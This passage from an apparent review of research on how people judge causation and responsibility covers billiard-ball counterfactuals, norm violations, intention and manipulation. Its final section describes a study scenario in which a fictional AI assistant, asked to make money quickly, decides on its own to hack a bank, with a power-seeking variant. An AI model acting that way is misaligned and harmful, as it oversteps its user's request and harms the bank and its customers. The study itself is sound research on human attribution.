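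To test the model, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed 82 people clips in which ball A hits ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. Some clips were paired so that the balls moved identically in both. In one pair, A knocks B through the gate both times. In the first clip, a brick would have blocked B if A hadn't been there. In the second, the brick is out of the way, so B would have gone in anyway. People agreed much more strongly that A caused B to go in when they saw the first clip. Another pair differed only in whether a "teleport" that would have carried B to the gate was switched on. A theory based only on which objects touched can't explain these differences in judgment.

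The participants also judged what would have happened without ball A. Among those who answered this question first, these judgments had a correlation of 0.99 with their judgments about causes. But they had seen replays with A removed, which may have encouraged them to judge causes by imagining A's absence. Among those who judged causes first, without this preparation, the correlation was still high, at 0.92, but they gave A somewhat more credit for knocking in a ball that would have gone in anyway. They may have been less sure what would have happened without A, or they may have cared about the push itself.

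The full model therefore includes more ways of making a difference. Besides removing a ball, one can shift its starting position slightly and check whether the target reaches the gate at a different time or place. This counterfactual test detects a transfer of force. One can also remove the other balls and check whether this one would have been enough, or shift the others slightly and check whether this one would still have mattered.

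These tests distinguish the two stone-throwers without fixing a variable. When one ball knocks the target in just before another would have, removing the first ball has only a 0.23 probability of changing whether the target goes in. But shifting the first ball changes the details of the outcome, and that ball would have been enough on its own. The late ball makes no difference of any kind. When a ball only knocks an obstacle out of the target's way, removing the ball probably makes the target miss, but shifting it slightly doesn't change the target's path. Gerstenberg and colleagues fit the weight of each test to people's ratings instead of setting it in advance, which makes the full model more realistic but also harder to refute.

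### Watching people imagine the alternative

High correlations don't prove that people run simulations while they watch. For more direct evidence, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, in *Eye-tracking causality*, recorded the eye movements of thirty people watching similar clips. Ten judged whether A caused B to go through the gate or prevented it, ten judged what would have happened without A, and ten judged only how close B came to the middle of the gate.

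Before the balls collided, 23 per cent of the eye movements in the group asked about causation went to the path B would have taken without A, even though their instructions hadn't mentioned any alternative. This compares with 22 per cent in the group asked about the alternative and 6 per cent in the group asked about the actual outcome. The model also predicted causal judgments better for people who looked along the imagined path more often, although with ten people this is only suggestive.

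Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the evidence. A look before the collision strictly reflects a prediction of where B will go if A isn't there, not a thought about where B would have gone. Gerstenberg separated the two in *What would have happened?* (2022), using clips in which a block in front of the gate sometimes moved, so that an early prediction could differ from a judgment made in hindsight. He found that predictions weren't enough to explain causal judgments and that people needed the counterfactual to make them.

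### When the cause can change its mind

Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, writes that a counterfactual simulation needs a mental model of the world, a way to change something in it and a way to work out the consequences. For billiard balls, the model is a rough version of Newton's laws. Simulating a person takes a different model, because if an obstacle disappears, a ball carries straight on, but a person may turn round and take a shorter route. To work out what someone would have done, an observer needs to know what that person wanted and believed, so inverse planning is needed here too.

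Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, combined the two in one model. In their animations, a red character tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue character can move boxes, which red cannot, and uses them to help or hinder red. The model infers blue's intention from its moves. It then removes blue, lets red plan its own way to the star many times over with some random variation, and counts how often the outcome changes. The two results combine in a weighted sum:

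responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × counterfactual

The term α is a constant, and the weights β₁ and β₂ come from people's ratings. "Intention" here means how likely it is that blue wanted the outcome that occurred. If blue tries to block red and red succeeds anyway, blue gets little credit for the success.

In the first experiment, 200 people, divided into four groups of 50, watched 30 animations. One group judged what blue intended, the second whether red would have succeeded without blue, the third how much effort blue put in, and the fourth how responsible blue was. In the second experiment, with 150 people and 24 animations, the characters also reasoned about each other, so blue could pretend to help. The table shows how closely different combinations of the other groups' average judgments predicted the responsibility ratings.

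| Prediction based on | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention alone | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual alone | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and counterfactual | 0.74 | not tested |
| Visible features, such as number of steps | 0.65 | 0.50 |

In the first experiment, adding the counterfactual to intention improves the correlation only slightly, but its effect is easier to see by comparing two of the animations. Blue seemed equally keen to help in both and made about the same effort, but red needed the help in only one. People held blue more responsible for the success when red needed the help. The counterfactual mattered more in the second experiment. The combined model describes the group's average ratings better than it describes most individuals. It was the best model for only 14 of the fifty people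 who rated responsibility, and a model with just one of the two factors fitted the others better.

One animation from the second experiment shows why a physics engine isn't enough. Blue picks up a box as if to clear the way, then leaves it where it was. Red, who was counting on the help, has to turn back and runs out of time. Blue changed what red believed but nothing in red's surroundings.

A third experiment tested how responsible people held red for its own failure. A hundred people watched red fail after blue had either helped or hindered it, and half of them had also seen an earlier round in which blue behaved the same way. Those who had seen the earlier round held red more responsible (72.7 against 44.0 on a scale of 0 to 100), apparently because red should have learned what to expect. Wu and colleagues modeled these ratings by asking whether red would have succeeded with a better-informed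 belief about blue, rather than by removing an agent.

Researchers have not yet settled which alternative people imagine. Imagining a character absent makes sense in a two-player game, but an army that loses a platoon leader appoints another, who might also have shelled A. A court of inquiry would more likely compare the platoon leader with a reasonable officer in the same post. Wu and colleagues list such replacements among the alternatives people may consider.

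### A match and a bolt of lightning

The counterfactual test doesn't account for intention, so Wu and colleagues had to add it as a separate term. The Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't account for it either. In one of Halpern's examples, a forest burns down after an arsonist drops a lit match and lightning strikes a tree. If either was enough to start the fire, the equation is "fire = match or lightning". If the fire needed both, it is "fire = match and lightning". Swapping the match and the lightning makes no difference in either equation, so the definition classifies the arsonist's act and the lightning the same way. The result would also be the same if wind had blown over a lantern instead of someone dropping a match.

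We could add a variable for the arsonist's wish to burn the forest, but the definition would treat it as one more event leading to the match, just as it would treat a build-up of charge leading to lightning. If he also had a second match ready in case the first went out, the fire would depend less on the first match, since it would have started even if the first had gone out. Yet most people would take the second match as proof that he meant to start the fire.

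## How norms decide which cause people name

Halpern's equations treat the arsonist's match and the lightning alike, but people explaining a fire usually name one cause. Norms strongly influence which one they name, and the best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment about pens.

### The professor and the assistant

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published the experiment in 2008. In their story, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, although she keeps emailing reminders of the rule. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to take an important message, but there are none left on her desk.

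If either Professor Smith or the assistant had left the pens alone, the receptionist would have had one, so both acts pass the but-for test. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) report how strongly people agreed that each had caused the problem, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for Professor Smith and 2.8 for the assistant. Different groups rated the two, so the people who rated the assistant weren't asked to make a comparison, yet on average they disagreed that the assistant had caused the problem.

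Professors and assistants in the story both typically take pens, so rarity can't explain why people name the professor as the cause. In 2009, Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby told participants that assistants never take pens and professors always do. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports that people still tended to name the professor. In another study, people were less inclined to name him if the department allowed professors to take pens too. People who disagree about the morality of abortion also disagree about what the person who performs one has caused.

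Many philosophers have seen this kind of selection as a distraction. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called the habit of picking one "invidious discrimination". Hitchcock and Knobe reply that someone who knows what depends on what can already predict events and answer any counterfactual, so naming a single cause must serve some other purpose. They think it identifies what is most worth changing. The department could prevent the next shortage by letting the professor carry on and stopping the assistant from taking pens, but making the professor obey the rule would plainly be better.

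In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward rejects the worry that causal claims can't be objective if norms affect causal judgments, partly because selecting a cause is only one of many kinds of causal judgment. This seems right. The department's rules affect whom people name as the cause, but not whether the desk would still have had a pen on it if someone hadn't taken one.

### Failing to water the plants

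Norms matter even more when the cause is a failure to act. If a neighbour agrees to water someone's plants but doesn't, and the plants die, people name the neighbour as the cause because the watering was the neighbour's job. By the but-for test, the failure of a stranger on the other side of the world to water the plants also caused their death, since they would have lived if the stranger had watered them.

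The philosopher Sarah McGrath defended this explanation in 2005, arguing that many kinds of standard can make an absence abnormal. *Absence and Abnormality* gives examples beyond duty. An alarm clock that doesn't ring can make someone late, because alarm clocks ought to ring. A man who doesn't wear a yarmulke in a synagogue can cause shock, because custom requires one.

In a similar case that Knobe tested in 2005, Lauren has the job of oiling a factory's machines and Jane doesn't. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. People rated their agreement that each woman caused the breakdown on a scale from 0 to 6, and the averages were 3.34 for Lauren and 0.37 for Jane. Lauren's score is barely above the midpoint, so people weren't sure that she caused the breakdown by forgetting, but they were far surer that Jane hadn't caused it. Both people in the pen story took something from the desk, whereas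 neither Lauren nor Jane did anything to the machine, so they differ only in the jobs they were assigned.

### Which alternatives come to mind

Hitchcock and Knobe explain these results by the counterfactuals people tend to consider. A student who fails a test after a night of drinking would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but she is much more likely to consider what would have happened if she had not been drinking. When something abnormal happens, people tend to imagine something more normal in its place, and seldom the reverse. Readers of the pen story therefore imagine the professor leaving the pens alone, see that the receptionist would have had one, and call the professor the cause. The receptionist would also have had a pen if the assistant had left the pens alone, but few readers imagine this.

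The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found this tendency using a story about a Mr Jones, who dies on his way home from work when a teenager runs a red light. Some participants read that Jones had left work early, and others that he had taken a scenic route. When asked how his family would complete the sentence "if only", participants mostly changed whatever had been unusual about his day. In a similar study about a card game, people asked how the outcome could have been different were much more likely to improve the losing hand than to worsen the winning one.

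Hitchcock and Knobe assume that people combine what usually happens and what ought to happen into a single sense of how normal an event is. They also think the habit of naming abnormal causes is useful. Unusual circumstances probably won't recur, so there is little point in planning around them, and a remedy that breaks another rule may cause new trouble. For example, if Jane leaves her own work to oil Lauren's machines, something else in the factory may go wrong. Listeners seem to understand this habit. According to *Learning from explanations*, people who know how a situation works can infer from an explanation how normal the cause was.

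### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues turned this account into a formula. Suppose C is the event in question, A is another event, and both happened. A person judging how strongly C caused the outcome imagines the situation many times. Sometimes the person imagines it without C, keeps everything else as it was, and checks whether the outcome disappears. This measures whether C was necessary. At other times the person imagines C happening, lets everything else vary, and checks whether the outcome still occurs. This measures whether C was sufficient. The strength of C is

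(1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Here P(C) is how readily people imagine C happening. It is higher for common events and for permitted ones.

If the outcome needed both events, removing C always prevents it, so necessity is 1. C is enough only when A also happens, so sufficiency is P(A), and the strength is (1 − P(C)) + P(C)P(A). If either event alone was enough, removing C does not prevent the outcome, because A still happens. Necessity is then 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is P(C).

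Suppose P is 0.1 for a forbidden act and 0.9 for a permitted one.

| | Forbidden act | Permitted act |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome needs both | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Either act is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The top row fits the pen story and also shows that one person's violation can weaken another's causal role. If the department had allowed both to take pens, each would have scored 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. The ban on professors lowers the assistant's score to 0.19, although the assistant does the same thing in both cases.

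Kominsky and colleagues found this weakening in 2015, and Icard and colleagues designed the formula partly to explain it. In one story, a motion detector goes off if two people are in a room, and Suzy and Billy walk in together. People rated Suzy as less of a cause when Billy wasn't supposed to be there. In another, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and his dice beat a target. The coin lands heads and he rolls a 12. People gave the coin less credit when the dice had to beat 11 than when they only had to beat 2. Both effects disappeared when either event alone was enough for the outcome, which also fits the formula, because the version for those cases doesn't include P(A).

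The bottom row of the table was a new prediction, which implies that breaking a rule should make someone less of a cause when either act is enough. To test it, Icard and colleagues analysed 426 people's answers to four stories about rules and 370 people's answers to four stories about chance. The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 7, that the event caused the outcome.

| | Both needed: normal event | Both needed: abnormal event | Either enough: normal event | Either enough: abnormal event |
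|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Chance | 4.58 | 5.58 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The order reversed for both rules and chance, but the sizes of the differences fit less well. If ratings rose in proportion to the formula's values, the reversal would be at least as large as the ordinary effect, but in the stories about rules it was less than half as large. Icard and colleagues predicted only the directions of the differences, so this doesn't refute their prediction, but something else may be raising the ratings of rule-breakers.

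When both events are needed, the formula predicts that lowering P(C) from 0.9 to 0.1 raises C's strength by only 0.08 if the other event is normal, but by 0.72 if it is abnormal. Wrongdoing should therefore raise someone's causal rating more when the other person has also done wrong. Gill and colleagues later found this pattern in stories about misdeeds such as stealing a library book, and again with machine parts that worked incorrectly, according to the summary in Ethical Psychology (2021).

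### Correlation instead of necessity

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, also think people imagine many versions of what happened, but they propose a different way to calculate an event's causal strength. In simple cases, it is the event's correlation with the outcome across the imagined versions. These versions stay fairly close to reality because, for each event, people keep what actually happened with probability s and otherwise draw a new result according to how likely it was beforehand. A value of 0.73 for s best fitted their experiments.

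This measure also explains the reversal. With the probabilities used above and s set to 0, the correlation is 0.94 for the abnormal event and 0.10 for the normal one when the outcome requires both events. When either event is enough, the correlation is 0.10 for the abnormal event and 0.94 for the normal one.

To tell the theories apart, Quillien and Lucas used a game in which a player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten was coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten were. The player drew four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. In this case, Icard and colleagues' formula rates the likely draws as stronger causes, while the correlation measure rates the unlikely ones as stronger, because the likely draws usually succeed and winning then depends on the unlikely ones. The 37 participants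 agreed more strongly that the unlikely draws had caused the win (6.45 on a scale from 1 to 9) than that the likely ones had (5.35).

In a larger experiment, a player drew from three urns in which 5, 50 and 95 per cent of the balls were coloured, and needed at least two coloured balls to win. When all three draws succeeded, people gave the most credit to the draw from the 50 per cent urn (6.52, against 5.52 for the hardest draw and 5.12 for the easiest), so people don't simply favour rare events. In another version, the player missed the easiest draw and so needed both of the others. People then gave the hardest draw more credit than the middle one (7.65 against 6.36), which suggests that they imagined rounds close to the one they had seen.

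The theories also disagree about simpler cases. When either of two events is enough to produce the outcome, Icard and colleagues' formula implies that the probability of one has no effect on the causal strength of the other. Kominsky and colleagues found no effect, but Morris and colleagues later found that people gave an event more credit when the other was unlikely, as the correlation measure predicts. The correlation measure therefore predicts people's judgments about games of chance better. But these games contain no rules that anyone could break. Applying the measure to the professor requires assuming that people imagine forbidden acts less readily, just as they do rare ones, and critics of the counterfactual account reject that assumption.

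### Does the wish to blame come first?

The psychologist Mark Alicke had offered a simpler explanation in 1992. In his story, recounted in The Psychologist, a man speeds home and has an accident. Some participants read that he wanted to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he wanted to hide cocaine. People were more likely to name him as the cause in the cocaine version, though he drove just as fast in both.

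Alicke thinks people judge the causes as they do because they want to blame the man with the cocaine. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) makes this part of a general model of blame, in which observers who react badly to someone exaggerate that person's control over events, accept weaker evidence or look for facts that support the blame. Defenders of the counterfactual account could answer that hiding cocaine is abnormal, so people more readily imagine the man staying at work. We can't tell from the story alone which explanation is right.

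Hitchcock and Knobe therefore looked for cases where someone broke a norm but nobody was to blame. In a study of 3,422 people, one story was about a hospital patient who needed two signatures to get a new drug. The pharmacist properly confirmed that the drug was in stock. The doctor signed although hospital policy forbade using the drug for the patient's condition, and the patient recovered. On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed more that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5), though nobody can be to blame for a recovery.

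In another story, which involved no people, a machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire both touch the battery. The machine is designed so that only the black wire touches it, but one day both wires do. People rated the red wire 4.9 as a cause and the black wire 2.7. The 327 participants who taught philosophy or had a doctorate in it gave ratings of 5.3 and 3.5, so training in drawing distinctions didn't remove the effect.

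A wish to blame can't explain the wires, and it doesn't easily explain the reversal, where the person who breaks a rule gets a lower causal rating. But a wish to blame may still add to the effect of norms. Among Icard and colleagues' stories in which both acts were needed, breaking a rule raised the causal rating least in the one story with a good outcome. Alicke had found something similar, and Icard and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to credit good results to someone who behaved badly.

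### What people hear in the question

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argued in 2016 that the question people are asked is ambiguous. "Did the professor cause the problem?" can mean either "Did his act contribute to it?" or "Is he accountable for it?" If people take it the second way, they should take excuses into account. Samland and Waldmann wrote stories about two gardeners whose fertilisers together ruin a plant bed. The owner had approved only one of the fertilisers. The gardener who used the unapproved one broke the rule whether he knew it or not, but people were less inclined to single him out when he had broken it unknowingly, as the accountability explanation predicts.

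This is a serious problem for any account that looks only at whether an act broke a rule. Defenders of the counterfactual account replied by asking people which alternatives were worth considering. The answers followed the same pattern, with people finding it less relevant to imagine an agent acting differently if the agent had broken a rule in ignorance. Malfunctioning tools also got higher causal ratings, even though nobody holds a tool accountable. Getting people to think about an alternative for reasons unrelated to morality changed their causal judgments in the same way. The counterfactual account can therefore explain judgments about ignorant agents, but only by adding that what an agent knew affects which alternatives seem relevant.

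Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, take the more radical position that when ordinary people say an agent caused something, they usually mean roughly that the agent was responsible for it. They don't think that people misunderstand the question or that blame distorts their answers.

To test this, Sytsma and colleagues distinguished what is usual for a group from what is usual for one person. They predicted that how often other professors take pens would not affect the professor's rating, since "everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse. They also predicted that people would see him as more of a cause if he took pens habitually. A habitual jaywalker seems more responsible for an accident than someone who jaywalks once, because the habit made an eventual accident more likely. The results matched both predictions. The finding about habits is hard for Hitchcock and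 Knobe's account to explain. A habit makes the act more normal for that person, so on that account people should see the act as less of a cause.

Sytsma and colleagues limit their claim to agents, so the red wire case doesn't refute it, but they need a separate explanation for machines. The reversal is harder for them to explain, because it isn't clear why Billy should be less responsible for setting off the detector when he had no business being in the room. In experiments, people also rate someone who breaks a pointless rule as more of a cause of a harm, even when the rule has nothing to do with the harm. Breaking such a rule shouldn't make anyone more responsible for the harm, so this result looks more like the bias that Alicke described.

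## Why deliberate acts count as stronger causes

A cause can stand out because it is a deliberate act, as well as because it breaks a rule. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people who trace a harm back through the events that led to it tend to stop at a free and deliberate human act. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, illustrate this with a fire. One man sets a shrub alight by throwing a lit cigarette into it, and a second man pours petrol on the flames. On Hart and Honoré's view, people will name the second man as the cause. If the wind had fanned the flames instead, people would trace the fire back past the wind to the man who threw the cigarette.

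People can also explain a harm by a deliberate act instead of a cause closer to the harm. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a diner who dies from poison in a meal. The poison explains the death until people learn that somebody put it there to kill the diner, and then the murderer's intention becomes the explanation. Denis Hilton and colleagues tested this idea with a car accident on an icy road. The ice formed from water that came from a storm, that someone spilled by accident, or that someone sprayed on the road on purpose, and participants rated different explanations of the accident. In these and similar experiments, people preferred voluntary acts to physical events as explanations, which supported Hart and Honoré.

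Courts face the same problem when a wrongdoer's act leads to harm only through another person's later act. British and American judges ask mainly whether that later act was foreseeable, but they may also ask whether it was voluntary, independent or criminal. Cheung and colleagues note that courts apply these tests inconsistently.

### Intention and foresight in a chain of events

David Lagnado and Shelley Channon published the standard experiments in 2008. Participants read about sequences of events that ended badly, then rated how much each key event had caused the outcome and how much blame it deserved. The first experiment varied where an event came in the sequence and whether it was a deliberate act, an unintentional act or a physical event. People rated deliberate acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events. They also gave later events higher ratings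 than earlier ones.

The second experiment varied intention and foreseeability separately, which is useful because someone who intends a result generally expects it. People again rated deliberate acts higher on both cause and blame, and they gave much higher ratings when the outcome was easy to foresee. Xiao and colleagues have since repeated this experiment and put their data, stimuli and analysis scripts online.

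The characters in Lagnado and Channon's stories acted independently. Cheung and colleagues, including Lagnado, studied cases where one person acts on another's instructions. In their first study, 90 people read that Adam told Ben how to attack Veronica and make it look like an accident, and that Ben attacked her and she died. Out of a total of 100, Ben's share of the causation was 58.4 and Adam's was 41.6. Their shares of the blame were closer, at 54.2 and 45.8. British and American criminal law, by contrast, does not treat the person who carries out a killing as more to blame than the person who ordered it.

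The third study varied outcome-intention. Each man wanted either to kill Veronica or only to "rough up" the victim, and she died in every version. People rated Adam as clearly less of a cause than Ben when Adam hadn't wanted her dead. When he had, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. A fourth study, with 384 people, found that Ben's intention also mattered, widening the gap between him and Adam. Some participants read about another event between the attack and the death, such as a fall downstairs because of an injured leg. This made no reliable difference to their ratings of cause or blame, although it had lowered ratings of cause in an earlier study that left the men's intentions vague. People may therefore use closeness to the harm partly as a substitute for information about what someone wanted or foresaw.

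### Would it have happened anyway?

One explanation for the effect of intention is that deliberate acts are more robust causes. A cause is robust if the outcome would still have followed in somewhat different circumstances. Intention makes a cause robust because a person who intends an outcome will adjust their actions to reach it, which Heider called equifinality. A gun that goes off by accident, by contrast, kills someone only if they happen to be in the way.

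Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (*Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, 2020) tested whether robustness affects people's judgments. In their game, a player throws a dart, and a computer then rolls one, two or three dice depending on how close the dart lands to the centre. The player wins if the dice add up to at least six, which happens in 1 of 6 cases with one die, 26 of 36 with two and 206 of 216 with three. People held the player more responsible for a win when more combinations of the dice would have produced it.

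A better throw also made winning more probable, so Grinfeld and colleagues had to separate robustness from probability. They illustrate the difference with two drugs for an illness from which 20 per cent of patients recover untreated. Drug X cures 60 per cent of patients whatever their background condition. Drug Y cures everyone with one condition but only 20 per cent of those with another. If the two conditions are equally common, both drugs cure 60 per cent of patients overall, but X is more robust. For a patient with the first condition, Y raises the chance of recovery by 80 percentage points and X by only 40, so if that patient recovers, Y looks like the stronger cause. But a doctor who gave X relied less on luck, and Grinfeld and colleagues expected people to hold that doctor more responsible for the recovery.

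Their later experiments kept the probability of winning and the player's skill constant, and people still held the player more responsible when the throw was more robust. But robustness did not raise people's ratings of how strongly the throw had caused the win. This fits poorly with the explanation, because Lagnado and Channon found that intention raises ratings of cause as well as blame. The players also wanted to win every time, so the experiments show that robustness can affect judgments of responsibility, but not that it is why intention matters.

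Cheung and colleagues' fourth study gives more direct evidence. On average, participants thought it 68.6 per cent likely that Adam would have hired someone else if Ben had been unavailable. For every ten points higher they rated this likelihood, they rated Adam about three points higher as a cause. The robustness account predicts this, because a replacement would have let Adam carry out his plan without Ben.

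The same study also has a result that the account does not explain. Participants thought Veronica's death more likely without Ben (22.6 per cent) than without Adam (14.8 per cent), so they saw Ben as less necessary, but they still rated him as the stronger cause. Cheung and colleagues suggest that Ben's physical contact with the victim may explain this. A small change in how he struck her would have changed her injuries, whereas a small change in Adam's instructions might have changed nothing. Gerstenberg and colleagues measured the same kind of sensitivity by slightly shifting a billiard ball.

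Robustness could also explain why people sometimes care about intention more than physical contact. Psychologists study this with double prevention, in which one person tries to bring about an outcome, a second tries to stop it and a third stops the second. The outcome depends on the third person, who never touches anything that produces it. Lombrozo (2010) argued that people think about causes both as dependence and as physical connection. If thinking about intentions makes people rely on dependence, intention should raise the third person's causal rating much more than the first's, since the first already has both kinds of link to the outcome. But *Revisiting Causal Pluralism* found, in two experiments with 400 and 450 people, that acting intentionally significantly raised both ratings. Intention seems to do more than make up for a missing physical connection.

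### Knowing enough to prevent it

Another explanation is that people can more easily imagine a knowledgeable agent preventing the harm. If the general in the artillery story had known about the workers, readers could easily picture him choosing B or postponing the exercise. Since he didn't know, they will probably imagine something he couldn't control, such as the workers coming on another day.

*Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments that support this explanation. Participants rated knowledgeable agents as more of a cause than ignorant agents who did the same thing, even when nobody intended the outcome or behaved immorally. They also thought of more ways the knowledgeable agents could have changed the outcome, and this statistically accounted for at least part of the difference in causal ratings.

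This explains the effect of foreseeability in Lagnado and Channon's second experiment well. It may also explain part of the effect of intention, because people infer something about what a person expected from what he wanted. In Cheung and colleagues' fourth study, participants' ratings of how far Adam could foresee Veronica's death rose from 50.3 to 76.5 when he wanted her dead. But knowledge can't easily explain why intention mattered in Lagnado and Channon's experiment, which varied foreseeability separately. Imagining alternatives also explains less when both people know what they are doing, since either Adam or Ben could have called off the attack.

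### Does blame distort the judgment?

Alicke's less flattering explanation is that people exaggerate the causal role of those they want to blame. *Making sense of (exceptional) causal relations* sets out the three links his theory distinguishes. The first runs from the agent's mind to the act (did he mean to do it?), the second from the act to the outcome (did it bring the outcome about?) and the third from the mind to the outcome (did he want and foresee it?). On Alicke's theory, someone who dislikes the agent will tend to see all three links as stronger than they are, instead of assessing each fairly on its own evidence. Lagnado and Channon thought their results fitted this theory better than an older one by the psychologist Kelly Shaver.

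Rogers, Alicke and colleagues (2019), in *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame*, tested for this distortion in judgments of intention. In one story, Melissa is at home with her daughter when she hears a man in the kitchen. She fires at a window to scare him, but the bullet bounces off a beam and misses him by less than an inch. Half of the 93 participants read that the man, a neighbour, was quarrelsome and widely disliked, and the other half read this about Melissa. When Melissa was the unpleasant one, participants rated her higher on an 11-point scale for blame (6.81 against 5.00), for how far she should have foreseen such a result (6.98 against 5.60) and for how far she intended to injure him (4.69 against 3.20).

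Rogers and colleagues argue that dislike made people blame Melissa more, which raised their judgments of foreseeability, which in turn raised their judgments of intention. Their statistical model fits that order, but it can't establish which judgment came first because all the ratings came from the same questionnaire. People might also reasonably suspect that a quarrelsome woman is more likely to want to hurt her neighbour. Better evidence of distortion is that participants thought the unpleasant Melissa came closer to killing him (9.53 against 8.00), although the bullet missed by the same distance in both versions.

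Participants weren't asked whether Melissa caused anything, so the study supports Alicke's explanation of causal ratings only by analogy. That explanation also doesn't easily explain the results of the experiments on knowledge, in which nobody behaved badly, or of the dart game, in which people were judging a success. Blame may add to the effect of intention on causal ratings, but part of that effect doesn't depend on disapproval.

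### Harm by an unplanned route

The explanations make different predictions about harm that an agent wanted but that happened in a way he didn't plan. *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance* discusses an example in which a man shoots at Mary and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her to death. He meant to shoot, he wanted her dead, and she would have lived if he hadn't fired. But it seems odd to say that he killed her, and many people would rather say that the pigs did.

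If causal judgments depended only on the wish to blame, the pigs should make little difference, because the man is just as wicked as if he had hit Mary. The robustness account explains the difference better, since a shot that misses by a mile kills somebody only if pigs happen to be in the right place. But although the shot is a fragile cause of Mary's death, the man's intention may be a robust one, because he might well have fired again. Anyone testing the account therefore has to specify whether people are judging the shot or the intention.

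In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw cite two relevant findings. In 2003, David Pizarro and colleagues found that people judged an agent less harshly when the route to the harm was more unusual, even when his intention and the severity of the outcome were the same. In 2008, Fiery Cushman found that people punished a failed attempt at harm less severely if the harm then happened through an unrelated cause than if no harm happened. The unrelated cause seems to have drawn their attention away from the attacker, whereas a strong wish to blame should have led them to connect him with the harm. Both findings concern moral judgments, however, and ratings of cause might not follow the same pattern.

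### Manipulated agents

Manipulation cases test the explanations in a different way, because a manipulated person may act deliberately and know what will happen. Phillips and Shaw told 78 people about a country that runs short of food after its farm machinery and food stores are destroyed. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, steal its food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government destroys the machinery and stores on purpose so that the workers will attack, while in the other it destroys them by accident.

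The workers knew nothing of any plan, so their situation was the same in both versions. But people agreed less strongly that the workers should be blamed when the government had planned the attack (4.35 against 5.32). A second study, with 334 people, kept the government's plan in both versions and changed only which village the workers attacked. People blamed the workers slightly more for attacking a village that wasn't part of the plan (4.27) than for attacking the intended one (3.89). They blamed the government about equally in both cases, so they weren't just shifting blame between the two. A third study traced the effect to whether people saw the government as controlling the workers.

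Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, asked which feature of manipulation affects these attributions. In one of their stories, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The pill makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he deliberately knocks over a table, which throws a man to his death. The tourist foresaw and intended all of this. In other versions, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee instead, or a startled dog knocks over the table.

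In seven experiments, Murray and Lombrozo separately varied whether the first party was an agent, acted on purpose, foresaw the results, wanted the second party to act, and wanted that act to cause the death. The last experiment compared a manipulator who changed the second party's surroundings with one who bypassed his mind, as the pill does by giving the businessman a desire he didn't arrive at himself. Bypassing the second party's mind lowered people's judgments of his responsibility the most.

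The businessman wants to kill, so wanting an outcome isn't enough to make someone fully responsible for it. Murray and Lombrozo argue that Cedric's death depends much more on the tourist's intention than on anything in the businessman's own character, because the pill would have replaced whatever wishes the businessman started the day with. Their explanation extends the robustness account from one agent to two. It applies less easily to Phillips and Shaw's workers, who presumably decided for themselves to raid the village, and this may be why changing the village had such a small effect.

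### When one of the agents is an AI

An AI system that carries out a request could look like a hired attacker, a manipulated businessman or just a tool. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about a fictional AI assistant used by millions. A user asks it to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself that the best way is to hack into accounts at a bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars.

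Fifty people rated how much each had caused the losses, from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 80.4 and Henry 42.2. The AI also got more blame (78.4 against 45.0), and participants thought it was better able to foresee the outcome. Of the explanations they gave in their own words, 26 per cent mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20 per cent autonomy and 18 per cent a broken norm.

Carro and Lagnado then changed who decided what, and in another study they swapped the roles of Henry and the AI. The table shows average ratings from both studies.

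| What happens | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI seeks power and chooses to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank, and he does | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, and Henry chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

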